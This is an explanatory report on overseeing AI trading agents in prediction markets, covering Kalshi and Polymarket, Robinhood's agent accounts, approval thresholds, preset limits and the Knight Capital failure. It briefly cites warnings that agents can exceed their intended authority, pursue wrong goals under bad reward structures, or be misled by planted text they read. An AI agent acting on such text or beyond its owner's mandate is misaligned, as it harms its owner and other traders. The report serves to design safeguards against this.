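# Human Oversight of AI Trading Agents and the Detection of Unusual Trading in Prediction Markets

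## How prediction markets, trading agents and market surveillance work

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a real-world event, such as an election, a military strike, a company's sales or a football match. The standard contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and $0 if it does not. Its price is therefore between $0 and $1, and traders read it roughly as the probability of the event. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), a "yes" contract priced at 40 cents implies a 40% chance.

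For decades, prediction markets were small university projects. Polymarket began letting customers trade event contracts with cryptocurrency in 2020. Kalshi followed in 2021 with approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and became the country's first fully regulated prediction market, as White recounts in *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there*. Programs now place a large share of orders, and some of the newer ones run on AI models that choose their own trades. This raises the questions of when a person should review what such a program does and how an exchange or regulator can detect trading that looks suspicious.

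### One order from start to finish

Suppose Kalshi lists a contract on whether a central bank will cut interest rates this month. A buyer who thinks the chance is about 30% sees the contract offered at 20 cents and orders 100. Kalshi first checks that her account holds the $20 and rejects the order if it does not. Another trader, who doubts the cut will happen, takes the other side by buying 100 "no" contracts at 80 cents and depositing $80. The exchange now holds $100, enough to pay whoever is right, so neither trader depends on the other's ability to pay. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) note in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that full funding of both sides was a condition of Kalshi's regulatory approval.

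The bank cuts rates. Kalshi resolves the contract, meaning it decides which outcome occurred, and pays the buyer $1 per contract. She receives $100 for the $20 she spent, before fees. If the bank had left rates alone, she would have lost her $20 and the other trader would have collected the $100. In general, a buyer of q contracts at price p can lose at most p × q and gain at most (1 − p) × q. If the true chance of the event is π, her expected profit is (π − p) × q, or $10 here if her estimate of 30% is right. She can also sell before the decision if the price rises.

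The limit on losses applies to each purchase separately, so a program that repeats this order fifty times puts $1,000 at risk. The exchange's check on funds stops the program only when the account is empty.

The buyer found her price in the order book, the list of traders' open offers to buy and sell. A trader whose offer waits in the book is a maker, and one who accepts it is a taker. Suppose makers had offered only 60 contracts at 20 cents and the next 200 at 22 cents. An order for 100 at the best available prices would have bought 60 at 20 cents and 40 at 22 cents, for a total of $20.80. Liquidity is the amount one can trade before the price moves. In a thin market, where liquidity is low, a modest order can shift the price and with it the apparent probability.

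Kalshi says that large institutional firms supply only about 5% of the matched bids on its exchange, and that more than 2,000 smaller market makers supply the rest. All of them can lose much more to a better-informed trader than a stock dealer, who typically loses a few cents when selling shares to such a buyer. A maker who sells "yes" at 20 cents to someone who already knows that the event will happen loses 80 cents. Makers stay in business because enough other customers overpay for "yes". Bartlett and O'Hara expect private knowledge to be most concentrated in markets about a single person or company. In their data, which run to March 2026, makers' profit in those markets averaged 1.91 cents per contract.

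### Two kinds of venue

Kalshi knows much more about its customers than the public can see. It must know their ages, for example, because it now sets a default deposit limit of $2,500 a month for users aged 18 to 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Kalshi Sets Default Monthly Deposit Limit at $2,500 for Under-21 Traders* (2026). Kalshi publishes the price of each trade and the side the taker chose, but it does not identify accounts across markets, so an outsider cannot tell whether ten trades came from one person or ten.

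On Polymarket's international venue, customers trade with cryptocurrency from wallets, which are accounts on a public blockchain, and anyone can read every trade a wallet has made. Each wallet is identified by a string of characters rather than a name, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. White wrote in 2025 that Polymarket asked users only to certify that they were not in the United States, and that many got around its basic location block. Polymarket has since moved towards identity checks for active traders and suspensions for people who disguise their location, according to Biometric Update's *Polymarket’s VPN crackdown puts prediction market ID controls under scrutiny*. That article relies on reports of the change and gives no figures for how many traders it affects.

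Polymarket also operates a separate US exchange. The company left the US market in 2022 after a settlement with the CFTC and returned at the end of 2025 by buying a licensed exchange. According to Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026), Polymarket US takes dollars and is regulated by the CFTC, and executives say they keep it isolated from the international business.

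Kalshi's staff can trace a suspicious trade to a customer file, but outside researchers cannot follow the account behind it. On Polymarket International, an outsider can follow a wallet for months without learning who owns it.

### Bots and AI agents

Most bots follow rules that someone wrote in advance. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) describes the common strategies. One is to buy "yes" and "no" together whenever the pair costs less than $1. If they cost 46 and 51 cents, the owner pays 97 cents for a guaranteed $1 and keeps 3 cents, less fees. Another is to watch the bitcoin price on a large crypto exchange and buy on Polymarket in the moments before its 15-minute bitcoin contracts catch up. Neither strategy requires a forecast, and the owner can state in one line what the program will do.

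An AI trading agent gathers information, forms an estimate and places orders without a person making each decision, and its owner may not know beforehand which markets it will enter. Polystrat, which the crypto project Olas launched in February 2026, is a consumer example. According to Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026), the user downloads an app, funds the agent's account by card or in cryptocurrency, and either accepts a default strategy (labelled "risky") or writes instructions in ordinary language. The agent monitors markets around the clock and trades on Polymarket autonomously. The user keeps custody of the account, grants the permissions the agent operates within, and can read a log of its activity. David Minarsch, a founding member of Olas, told Castro (2026), in *AI Agents Take The Reins Of Prediction Markets*, that these constraints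 should keep a single "hallucination", a confident error by the AI model, from ruining the user.

The vendors' figures do not establish how well such agents trade. Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025), a company round-up that predates Polystrat, reports "up to ~74% accuracy" for "selected" earlier agents. Olas chose the agents, and the figure is the best case. An accurate agent can also lose money. If it buys favourites at 80 cents and wins 74% of the time, it loses 6 cents per contract on average.

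Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave AI models real money and tools to find markets, do research, record their beliefs and execute trades. According to the summary in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost money, between 16% and 31%. The test covered a single short period, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so it is weak evidence of what today's best agents would earn.

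### How much trading, and how much of it by machine

Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), using data from the media firm The Block, reports that the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $2.0 billion in July 2025 to $53.0 billion in July 2026, then came to $47 billion in August. Sport accounts for most of the growth. Trading was heavier in the autumn. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* cites a count by the data site DeFi Rate of $19.46 billion in the week of 21–27 September, of which Kalshi had 80.5%, Polymarket US 14.6% and Polymarket International 5.0%. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that nearly half of Kalshi's third-quarter volume, about $68 billion of $142 billion, came from parlays, which are bets that bundle several outcomes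 into one.

These totals show the overall trend but are unreliable for finer comparisons. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that Polymarket's raw records list both sides of each match, so simply adding them up counts the same money twice. The totals also include wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to create the appearance of activity. Columbia University researchers attributed an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years to this practice, though their study had not been peer-reviewed when Bloomberg covered it in *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

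Most Polymarket users trade small amounts. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) sampled nearly 12,000 accounts and found a median of 46 trades in six weeks, with an average trade of $6.50. But 11% of the accounts made at least 1,000 trades in that time.

*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, gives the best count of automated traders. It covers all 2.3 million wallets that traded on Polymarket's international venue between September 2025 and mid-August 2026. It classes a wallet as automated if, in any month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. About one wallet in 200 met this test, or 12,685 in total. These wallets made 63% of all trades and moved 28% of the money. In August, trades with at least one of them on either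 side accounted for 49% of the money matched.

Bitquery calls its measure of automated trading a lower bound because it counts programs that stop at night or trade slowly as people. That is mostly fair, but the measure can also overcount, because it treats a wallet's whole record as automated if the wallet met the test in a single month. When wallets are classified separately for each month, the automated shares fall to 56.5% of trades and 23.9% of the money.

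A bigger limitation is that the count covers only Polymarket International, which had just a twentieth of the three exchanges' volume by late September. No comparable count exists for Kalshi, where outsiders cannot follow accounts. The closest substitute is a breakdown of Kalshi's election markets in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), in which users with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of traders and 78.7% of dollar volume. These users either watch the market continuously or trade by algorithm, and the data do not separate the two.

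No one knows how many machine-run wallets are operated by AI agents. Bitquery's timing test cannot distinguish AI agents from fixed-rule bots, and its results suggest that it mostly detects fixed-rule bots. Machine-run wallets had 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settling and 16% in markets more than a week from settling, which is the pattern one would expect from programs that win by reacting fast. The test would classify an AI agent that reads the news and places three orders a day as a person.

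The profits of bots are easy to overstate, too. Chepkova cites a review of Polymarket's leaderboard that judged 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets to be bots, but a leaderboard leaves out the wallets that lost money. Bitquery found that 34% of bot-run wallets made a profit after fees, compared with 38% of other wallets, across all the markets that opened and settled during nine days in August.

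### Control before the order, surveillance during and after

Oversight of this trading involves two jobs. The first is pre-trade control, which determines whether an order may go out. A person may have to accept the order first (pre-trade approval), or the agent may have a mandate, a set of limits on money, markets, order size and loss within which it can trade without approval. Pre-trade control also includes a stop control, which halts the agent and cancels its open orders at once. Kalshi's check that the buyer has her $20 is a very simple pre-trade control.

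Surveillance covers orders and trades both as they happen and afterwards. Software flags trades or accounts for review, and an analyst decides whether to take each alert further. Suspicious trades are few compared with the total. Kalshi's record held 258.7 million trades by March 2026. From January to mid-May of that year, the exchange flagged and investigated just over 400 suspicious trades, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes*, 2026). That was already more than twice the number for all of 2025.

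Agent owners and exchanges see different things, so neither can do the other's oversight. An agent's owner can inspect its instructions, the material it read and the reasons it logged, but only for one account. The exchange can compare all its accounts, but it sees little more of each order than the market, side, price and quantity. So an owner might catch an agent that has misread a contract's deadline, while a surveillance team would have no reason to investigate, since foolish bets are lawful. If two accounts wash trade with each other, each account's orders can look sensible alone, so only someone who sees both will notice. Human approval does not help when the person approving has inside information and wants to trade on it. Prosecutors allege that a US soldier who traded on Polymarket had such information.

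People disagree about where to focus oversight of trading agents. One view is that a person should approve every consequential trade before the agent sends it. Another is that the owner should set the agent's mandate in advance, keep a stop control and otherwise let the agent trade. A third relies mainly on surveillance by the exchange, because no individual owner can see the whole market. A fourth would vary the rules by contract, with the strictest rules for markets where a few people know the outcome early or can bring it about.

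## The case for human approval of each consequential trade

Supporters of pre-trade approval want a person to accept each consequential order before an AI agent sends it. Small routine orders can go out unchecked, so the person can focus on orders where a mistake would be expensive.

An agent takes its instructions in ordinary language and can misread them. An owner who writes "bet on a rate cut if the jobs data look weak" may mean a cut at this month's meeting, while the agent buys a contract on the whole year. The agent may also rely on a news article that is out of date. When the US brokerage Robinhood opened its platform to customers' agents in May 2026, it warned that agents can "misinterpret instructions" and "act on incomplete or outdated information" (Robinhood, 2026). The comparison site Finder cites an academic review that documents two more problems, hallucination and vulnerability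 to manipulated data. Manipulated data is a particular worry in prediction markets, because someone who wants to move a price can plant a false report where agents will read it. An owner who approves each trade knows what she wanted and can catch some of these errors before they cost her money.

A mistaken trade is harder to correct after it has gone through. A person can correct a chatbot's wrong answer by asking again, but the other party to a trade normally doesn't have to reverse it. To get out of the position, the agent's owner must sell at whatever price other traders now offer. Suppose her agent mistakenly buys 1,000 contracts at 22 cents when the best bid is 18 cents. Selling at once costs her $40, if buyers want all 1,000 at that price. If the event has meanwhile been decided against her, she loses the full $220 she paid.

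Approval also leaves a record that a named person saw the order and accepted it. An investigator asking whether the order was deliberate will want this evidence of what the owner knew. Without it, the owner can claim that she never intended the trade, the broker can reply that the software was hers, and the AI developer can point to her instructions. The record matters less for deciding who is legally to blame, since brokers can assign blame by contract. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page, tells customers that they are responsible for their agent's trades, including those it places without their confirmation.

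### What FINRA and the AI developers ask for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokers, addressed AI agents in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), which has a new section on generative AI. Its concerns overlap with those of supporters of human approval. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, FINRA warned of agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority, mishandle sensitive data or are hard to audit. It also mentioned gaps in the agents' knowledge of the field and badly designed reward structures, which can train an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

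FINRA's 2026 oversight report does not require a person to approve every trade. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the report's passage on agents lists steps that firms "may want to consider". On generative AI more broadly, DLA Piper reads FINRA as expecting "at least some level of human oversight and/or modified quality control testing". A broker could meet that expectation by checking a sample of an agent's work afterward. Another law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), describes monitoring practices of this kind: keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model was in use and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias.

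Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) finds more in the report, arguing that a broker's supervision and record-keeping duties change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate text. FINRA was still collecting information after the report came out. Its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, invited brokers in a post to explain how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

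FINRA's report has limited reach here. It addresses brokers, and Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that its customers connect. The CFTC also regulates event contracts, so FINRA's guidance is at most a model for them. Even in the stock market, it is unsettled who oversees customers' agents. House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 to ask about this, according to Finder.

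The companies that make the underlying models also require human review of some financial decisions. OpenAI's usage policies, effective October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including financial activities and credit, without human review. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classes investment advice and other financial decisions as high-risk uses. It requires businesses that offer such services to consumers to have a qualified professional review the advice or decision before it is final, and to disclose that AI is involved. Those versions are a year old, and both companies revise their policies from time to time.

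It is unclear how either rule applies to someone who lets an agent trade her own money. OpenAI's policy gives no dollar figure for "high-stakes", and Anthropic's fits an advisory firm with clients better than a hobbyist with $500. If Anthropic's rule did apply, the hobbyist's own approval would not satisfy it, because she is not a qualified professional. In practice, the policies have not ruled out unattended trading. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood's customers can pick models from both companies and switch off trade approval.

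### Robinhood's agent accounts, step by step

Robinhood offers two ways to trade through an agent. Since 27 May 2026, customers have been able to connect an outside agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems act in other services. On 29 September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app. Robinhood (2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts by then.

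The customer first opens a separate Robinhood account and deposits money for the agent to use. The agent can place trades only in that account, so a mistake cannot drain the rest of her portfolio. But an outside agent can still read the positions, balances, account numbers and order history of all her Robinhood accounts, and whatever it reads goes to the AI provider's systems.

At the May launch, Robinhood promised that agents would show customers a preview of an order before placing it "when appropriate". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from June, lists the functions that an outside agent could call. One simulates a stock order and returns warnings, and a separate one places the order. The page gives no rule that the agent must simulate an order before placing it, and it warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. For these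 early users, approval therefore seems to have depended largely on the agent following an instruction to ask, which is a poor safeguard against an agent that misreads instructions.

A setting that holds the order until the customer responds is more reliable, and Robinhood has since introduced one. In the in-app version, approval of each trade is on by default, and the customer can turn it off at any time. For outside agents, Finder reported in November 2026 that approvals were still rolling out and some customers did not yet have them. The only manual approval in the May announcement was an optional one for purchases with the agent's credit card, so customers could require approval of every card purchase before all of them could require it for trades.

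The customer gets a phone notification after each trade, and the app shows a running record of activity, profit and loss. These help her spot a pattern of bad trades, but each notification arrives too late to prevent the trade it reports.

Finally, she can disconnect the agent with one tap, but this may not cancel orders that are waiting in the market. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers a pre-release test by the company's own staff, disabling the agent stops new instructions but leaves orders that Robinhood has already received in force. The terms for customers may differ. If they are the same, she must cancel her open orders separately.

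Robinhood plans to add a feature called "Loops" that may lead some customers to turn off approval, which is on by default. Loops will let an agent carry out a standing instruction around the clock, and one of the company's examples is a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight. With approval on, an agent that found an opportunity at 3 a.m. would have to wait for the customer to wake up and approve the trade. In the staff test, scheduled tasks could run as often as once a minute and, with approval off, keep trading until the user paused or deleted them.

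None of this yet applies to prediction markets on Robinhood. In May the company said that support for event contracts was "coming soon". By its second-quarter results, it had extended agent trading from stocks to options and crypto, and in July The Information wrote that event contracts "could follow". Finder still listed them as unsupported in November. It also says that Webull, a rival broker, already lets customers' agents trade event contracts. Robinhood has a commercial reason to catch up, since its joint venture with the trading firm Susquehanna opened an event-contract exchange, Rothera, in June.

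### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose an agent proposes to buy 50,000 "yes" contracts at 20 cents each on whether a central bank will cut interest rates this month, because an article quotes a governor predicting a cut "at the next meeting". That meeting is on the 2nd of next month, so the contracts will almost certainly pay nothing. A reviewer who sees only the market, side, price and quantity has no reason to object. She would find the error if she compared the contract's deadline with the date of the meeting.

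A request that gave her a fair chance would look something like this:

| Item | What the request contains | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Buy 50,000 "yes" at 20 cents or less; the request expires in ten minutes | Wrong side, an extra zero |
| Maximum loss | $10,000 plus fees, or $12,500 with the contracts already held | A large position built from small orders |
| Reason | The agent puts the chance at 30%; the market price implies 20% | A forecast that makes no sense to the owner |
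| Sources | The article, its date and a link | Stale, false or non-public information |
| Resolution terms | Pays if the bank announces a cut by the 31st, as published on its website | A missed deadline, an event defined differently from the headline |

The resolution terms should come directly from the exchange. An agent that has misunderstood a contract will probably misdescribe it too, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has no independent way to catch the error. For the same reason, a link and a date for each source are more useful than a paraphrase. If a source turns out to be a message from a friend at the central bank, the trade may rely on inside information, which is a more serious problem than a wrong forecast.

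The approval should cover only the order shown on the screen. If the reviewer accepts a purchase at 20 cents and the price rises to 26 before the agent acts, the agent should have to ask again. Otherwise she has approved a general idea, which is closer to approving a whole strategy in advance.

Robinhood's preview covers the first row of the table. The company says the preview shows all the details of the order, and the function behind it adds warnings from a simulation. Robinhood does not mention the agent's reasons or sources in its descriptions of the preview. Its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but they do so after something has gone wrong. The preview does not currently need resolution terms, because shares have none. If Robinhood uses the same screen for event contracts without adding those terms, it will leave out the item most likely to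 reveal the central-bank mistake.

### When a review is worth its cost

A rule requiring human approval of each consequential trade needs a definition of "consequential", and the obvious candidate is a dollar threshold. The central-bank order can illustrate how an owner might set one, using figures assumed for clear arithmetic.

The order costs $10,000. If 2% of such orders are total mistakes, in which the owner loses everything she paid, and a reviewer catches 70% of them, review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.70 × $10,000 = $140 per order. Review costs $15 of the reviewer's time, plus or minus any change in the price while the agent waits. A one-cent rise adds $500 to the cost of 50,000 contracts, and a rise of a tenth of a cent adds $50.

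| Order | Price rise during review | Average saving | Cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 contracts at 20 cents | 1 cent | $140 | $515 | −$375 |
| 50,000 contracts at 20 cents | 0.1 cent | $140 | $65 | +$75 |
| 12,500 contracts at 80 cents | 1 cent | $140 | $140 | $0 |

In general, let m be the chance of a total mistake, c the share that the reviewer catches, p the price, q the number of contracts, t the cost of the reviewer's time and d the price rise during the delay. Review pays for itself when

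m × c × p × q > t + d × q.

The saving from review and the cost of delay both grow with the size of the order. If d is greater than m × c × p, no order is large enough to justify review, because each extra contract adds more to the cost than to the saving. At a price of 20 cents, that limit is 0.28 cents. Review therefore saves money on orders above about 8,300 contracts, or $1,670, if the price rises by 0.1 cents, but never does if the price rises by one cent. The 80-cent order does better in the table because the same $10,000 buys fewer contracts, so a one-cent rise costs less.

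So the speed of the market matters at least as much as the size of the order. An agent that trades a contract on next year's election can usually wait an hour for its owner's answer. An agent that trades 15-minute bitcoin contracts can't wait that long, so an owner who insists on approval has in effect decided not to use that strategy.

Many agent accounts are also too small for a $15 review. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported just over $100 million in nearly 100,000 agent accounts, an average of roughly $1,000 each. Even with no delay, a $15 review pays for itself only on orders of about $1,070 or more. An owner who glances at her phone for a minute and values that minute at 50 cents breaks even on a $36 order, but only if she still catches 70% of mistakes. She is unlikely to read the resolution terms in that time.

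The calculation leaves out a good deal, even if only the owner's interests count. Most mistakes do not lose the whole stake. An agent that buys the wrong contract at a fair price exposes the owner to a risk she did not want, but on average it loses her little beyond fees. If the typical mistake cost a quarter of the stake, review would save $35 and fail to cover its cost in every row of the table. Reviewers also reject good orders. If a sound order of this size earns $1,000 on average and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, the owner gives up another $49 per order reviewed. In favor of review, the price sometimes falls during the delay, and an agent that is not racing to act on news may lose nothing on average by waiting. The 70% figure for reviewers' performance is also a guess.

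An agent can also stay under a dollar threshold by accident. If the limit is $1,000 and the agent buys $900 of the same contract eleven times, it has spent $9,900 without human approval. The owner can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total position in a market and in closely related ones.

The largest omission is harm to other traders. When the owner loses $10,000 on a mistaken order, the people who sold to her agent gain it, so the loss that dominates her calculation is mostly a transfer. She has no reason to count the harm her order does to others by distorting the price. A mistaken order for 50,000 contracts might push the price from 20 to 30 cents, and people who take 30% as a reliable estimate of the probability may then buy at the inflated price. In a thin market, a $300 order could do the same. A threshold based on how far an order would move the price would catch that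 order, which a threshold based on the owner's possible loss would miss.

An owner who decides whether to review trades by looking only at her own expected losses will decide wrongly when her agent trades profitably on inside information. Her expected loss is small, so review appears to save her almost nothing, and rejecting the order would cost her the profit. But the traders on the other side would want that order stopped more than any other.

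Thousands of owners may also rely on the same few models. If one model misreads a contract's deadline in 10,000 accounts and buys $100 worth in each, the orders total $1 million, though each is far below any threshold a single owner would sensibly set.

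## The case for preset limits and a human stop control

Supporters of preset limits want the owner to use her judgement before trading starts, when she sets the agent's mandate, and to step in after that only to stop the agent.

The main argument for preset limits and a human stop control is speed, since some strategies, such as trading 15-minute bitcoin contracts, leave no time for human approval. In *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Leif Abraham, a co-founder of the New York investing app Public, says that agents can monitor markets while their users are away and execute strategies that they could not physically carry out themselves.

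The owner is also well placed to set limits, because she knows how much she can afford to lose and which subjects she understands. She may be no better than the agent at judging whether a contract at 22 cents is cheap. She can set the limits without time pressure, and software will apply them the same way to every order.

A preset limit caps the loss from a mistake but does not detect the mistake. An agent that misreads a contract's deadline can still buy $250 of the wrong contract under a $250 limit. Supporters accept such losses in advance, provided they stay small.

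### What each control does

A mandate for an agent with $5,000 might look like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

| Control | Example setting | Failure it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate funds | $5,000 in an account of its own, with withdrawals blocked | A faulty agent drains the owner's other savings |
| Order size | $150 per order | An extra zero |
| Price limit | At most 3 cents above the last trade | Overpaying in a thin market |
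| Position limit | $250 at risk on any one event | Many small orders that add up to a large bet |
| Loss limit | Stop after losing $500 in a day | A strategy that keeps losing |
| Permitted markets | Economic data, company results, court rulings | Bets on subjects the owner doesn't understand |
| Message rate | 20 orders, changes and cancellations a minute | A program stuck in a loop |
| Duplicate check | Hold an order that repeats a recent one | Buying twice after a lost confirmation |
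| Stop control | One command halts the agent and cancels its open orders | Whatever the other limits missed |

A position limit can stop small orders from adding up to a large bet, but only if it counts unfilled orders as well as completed trades. Suppose the agent holds $150 of contracts on one event and has unfilled orders to buy another $200. A system that counts only completed trades shows $150, well within the limit, but the owner will have $350 at risk if those orders fill.

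A price limit matters most where few contracts are on offer. If traders offer 100 contracts at 20 cents and the next 400 at 45 cents, an agent that orders 500 at the best available prices pays 40 cents on average. If the last trade was at 20 cents, an agent with the 3-cent limit buys 100 and stops.

Duplicate orders are harder to catch. An agent might send an order, lose its connection before the exchange confirms the trade, and send the order again. But an agent that deliberately buys in equal instalments produces the same pattern, so a check that blocks every repeated order will block some sound ones. A better check gives each instruction a reference number and compares the total bought with the total the instruction allowed.

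The list of permitted markets can also keep the owner out of legal trouble. If she works for a drug company and lets the agent read her emails, she should exclude contracts on that company, because the agent might otherwise trade on inside information in her emails.

All these checks belong in software that sits between the agent and the exchange and that the agent cannot change. The Swedish business site Realtid notes that text an AI agent reads can mislead it into acting against its owner's interests. If that happens, a limit written only in the agent's instructions may fail.

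Some limits should block an order and others should only warn. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A trader cannot override a hard block or avoid it by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block has a lower threshold, and ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, to override it. An agent's owner could use a soft block to review the few orders that come close to a limit and let the rest go through. This would give her some of the benefit of pre-trade approval with much less effort.

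### Knight Capital, control by control

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

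The trouble began with an update to the program that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a setting that Knight had reused for the new code switched on an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Knight had designed Power Peg to stop once it filled a customer's order, but in 2005 the firm moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. From 212 small customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with an unwanted $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others that it did not own and now owed.

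Several of the controls in the table above were missing, or existed but did not work:

- **Duplicate check.** No control compared the orders leaving the program with the customer orders that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program.
- **Price limit.** Knight capped prices at 9.5% away from the best market quote. The cap did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that kind. Even where it applied, it would have let through any number of mistaken trades at ordinary prices.
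- **Position limit.** The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Some trading groups had limits too, which left out orders still waiting in the market.
- **Loss limit.** Knight could automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses grew too large. It had no such shutdown for the program that failed.
- **Monitoring.** Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their screen didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
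- **Stop control.** Knight had no procedure that told technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg there as well.

A reviewer who had approved each of the 212 customer orders would have found nothing wrong, because the orders were genuine and the mistake arose after the point where a person would normally look. An enforced position limit would have worked much better. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit should have halted the program within seconds.

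The Knight case supports a human stop control less strongly. People were watching and had 45 minutes to act, but they didn't clearly understand the problem, had no rule for when to stop trading, and made things worse with their first attempt at a fix. People could have done more before trading began. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the update could have prevented the incident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one trading desk accidentally used test data in a live market. It fixed that desk's system without asking whether others needed similar controls.

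An account that trades fully funded event contracts can't lose more than its deposit, but it can lose the whole deposit quickly. An agent stuck in a loop that spends $20 per order would empty a $5,000 account in 250 orders, which would take about a sixth of a second at Knight's pace. Other traders would also suffer. In 37 stocks, Knight's mistaken trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, and a much smaller sum could have the same effect in a thin prediction market.

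### What US and EU rules require, and of whom

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted less than two years earlier. The firm paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that give their customers such access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

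The original version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to set a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed it. The broker must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The financial limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so neither a customer nor her software can loosen them.

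The EU has a more detailed standard, known as RTS 6, for investment firms that trade by algorithm. In the text that the European Commission (2016) adopted, a firm must set limits before it deploys an algorithm, covering the number of instruments and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the published version, then adds controls on live trading:

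- Price, order-size and message limits apply to every instrument, and each order counts towards them from the moment the firm sends it.
- An algorithm that has repeated its strategy a set number of times switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately. ESMA (2017) calls this power essential, particularly when an algorithm misbehaves.
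- The trader and an independent risk team both monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

Human approval of individual orders has a small place in this scheme. A firm may send an order that a limit has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. A firm whose traders approved every order would still need the other controls. ESMA points out that an algorithm that chooses the price, size or timing of an order still creates risks, even if a trader then approves the order. ESMA's briefing is non-binding guidance. It followed a review of firms' controls that ESMA and national regulators carried out after a mistaken Citigroup order set off the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

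Both regimes therefore rely on automatic limits for individual orders and use people to set the limits, watch the trading and step in. This gives reasonable support to the preset-limits view, though the rules assume professional firms with staff to do these jobs. The EU standard requires the risk team to be independent enough to challenge the trader, but a retail owner who sets her agent's limits has no such team.

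Neither regime was written for the owner of a hobby agent. If her agent buys US shares, the broker that sends the order to the exchange must apply the SEC rule's checks, whether a person or a program placed the order. That rule covers securities, however, and the CFTC regulates Kalshi's event contracts as derivatives. RTS 6 imposes duties on investment firms and certain other members of trading venues. If such a firm gives a client direct electronic access to a market, it is responsible for the client's compliance, and ESMA says it is solely responsible if the client is not a regulated firm. The EU rules would affect her only through a firm of that kind, and only when she trades financial instruments they cover.

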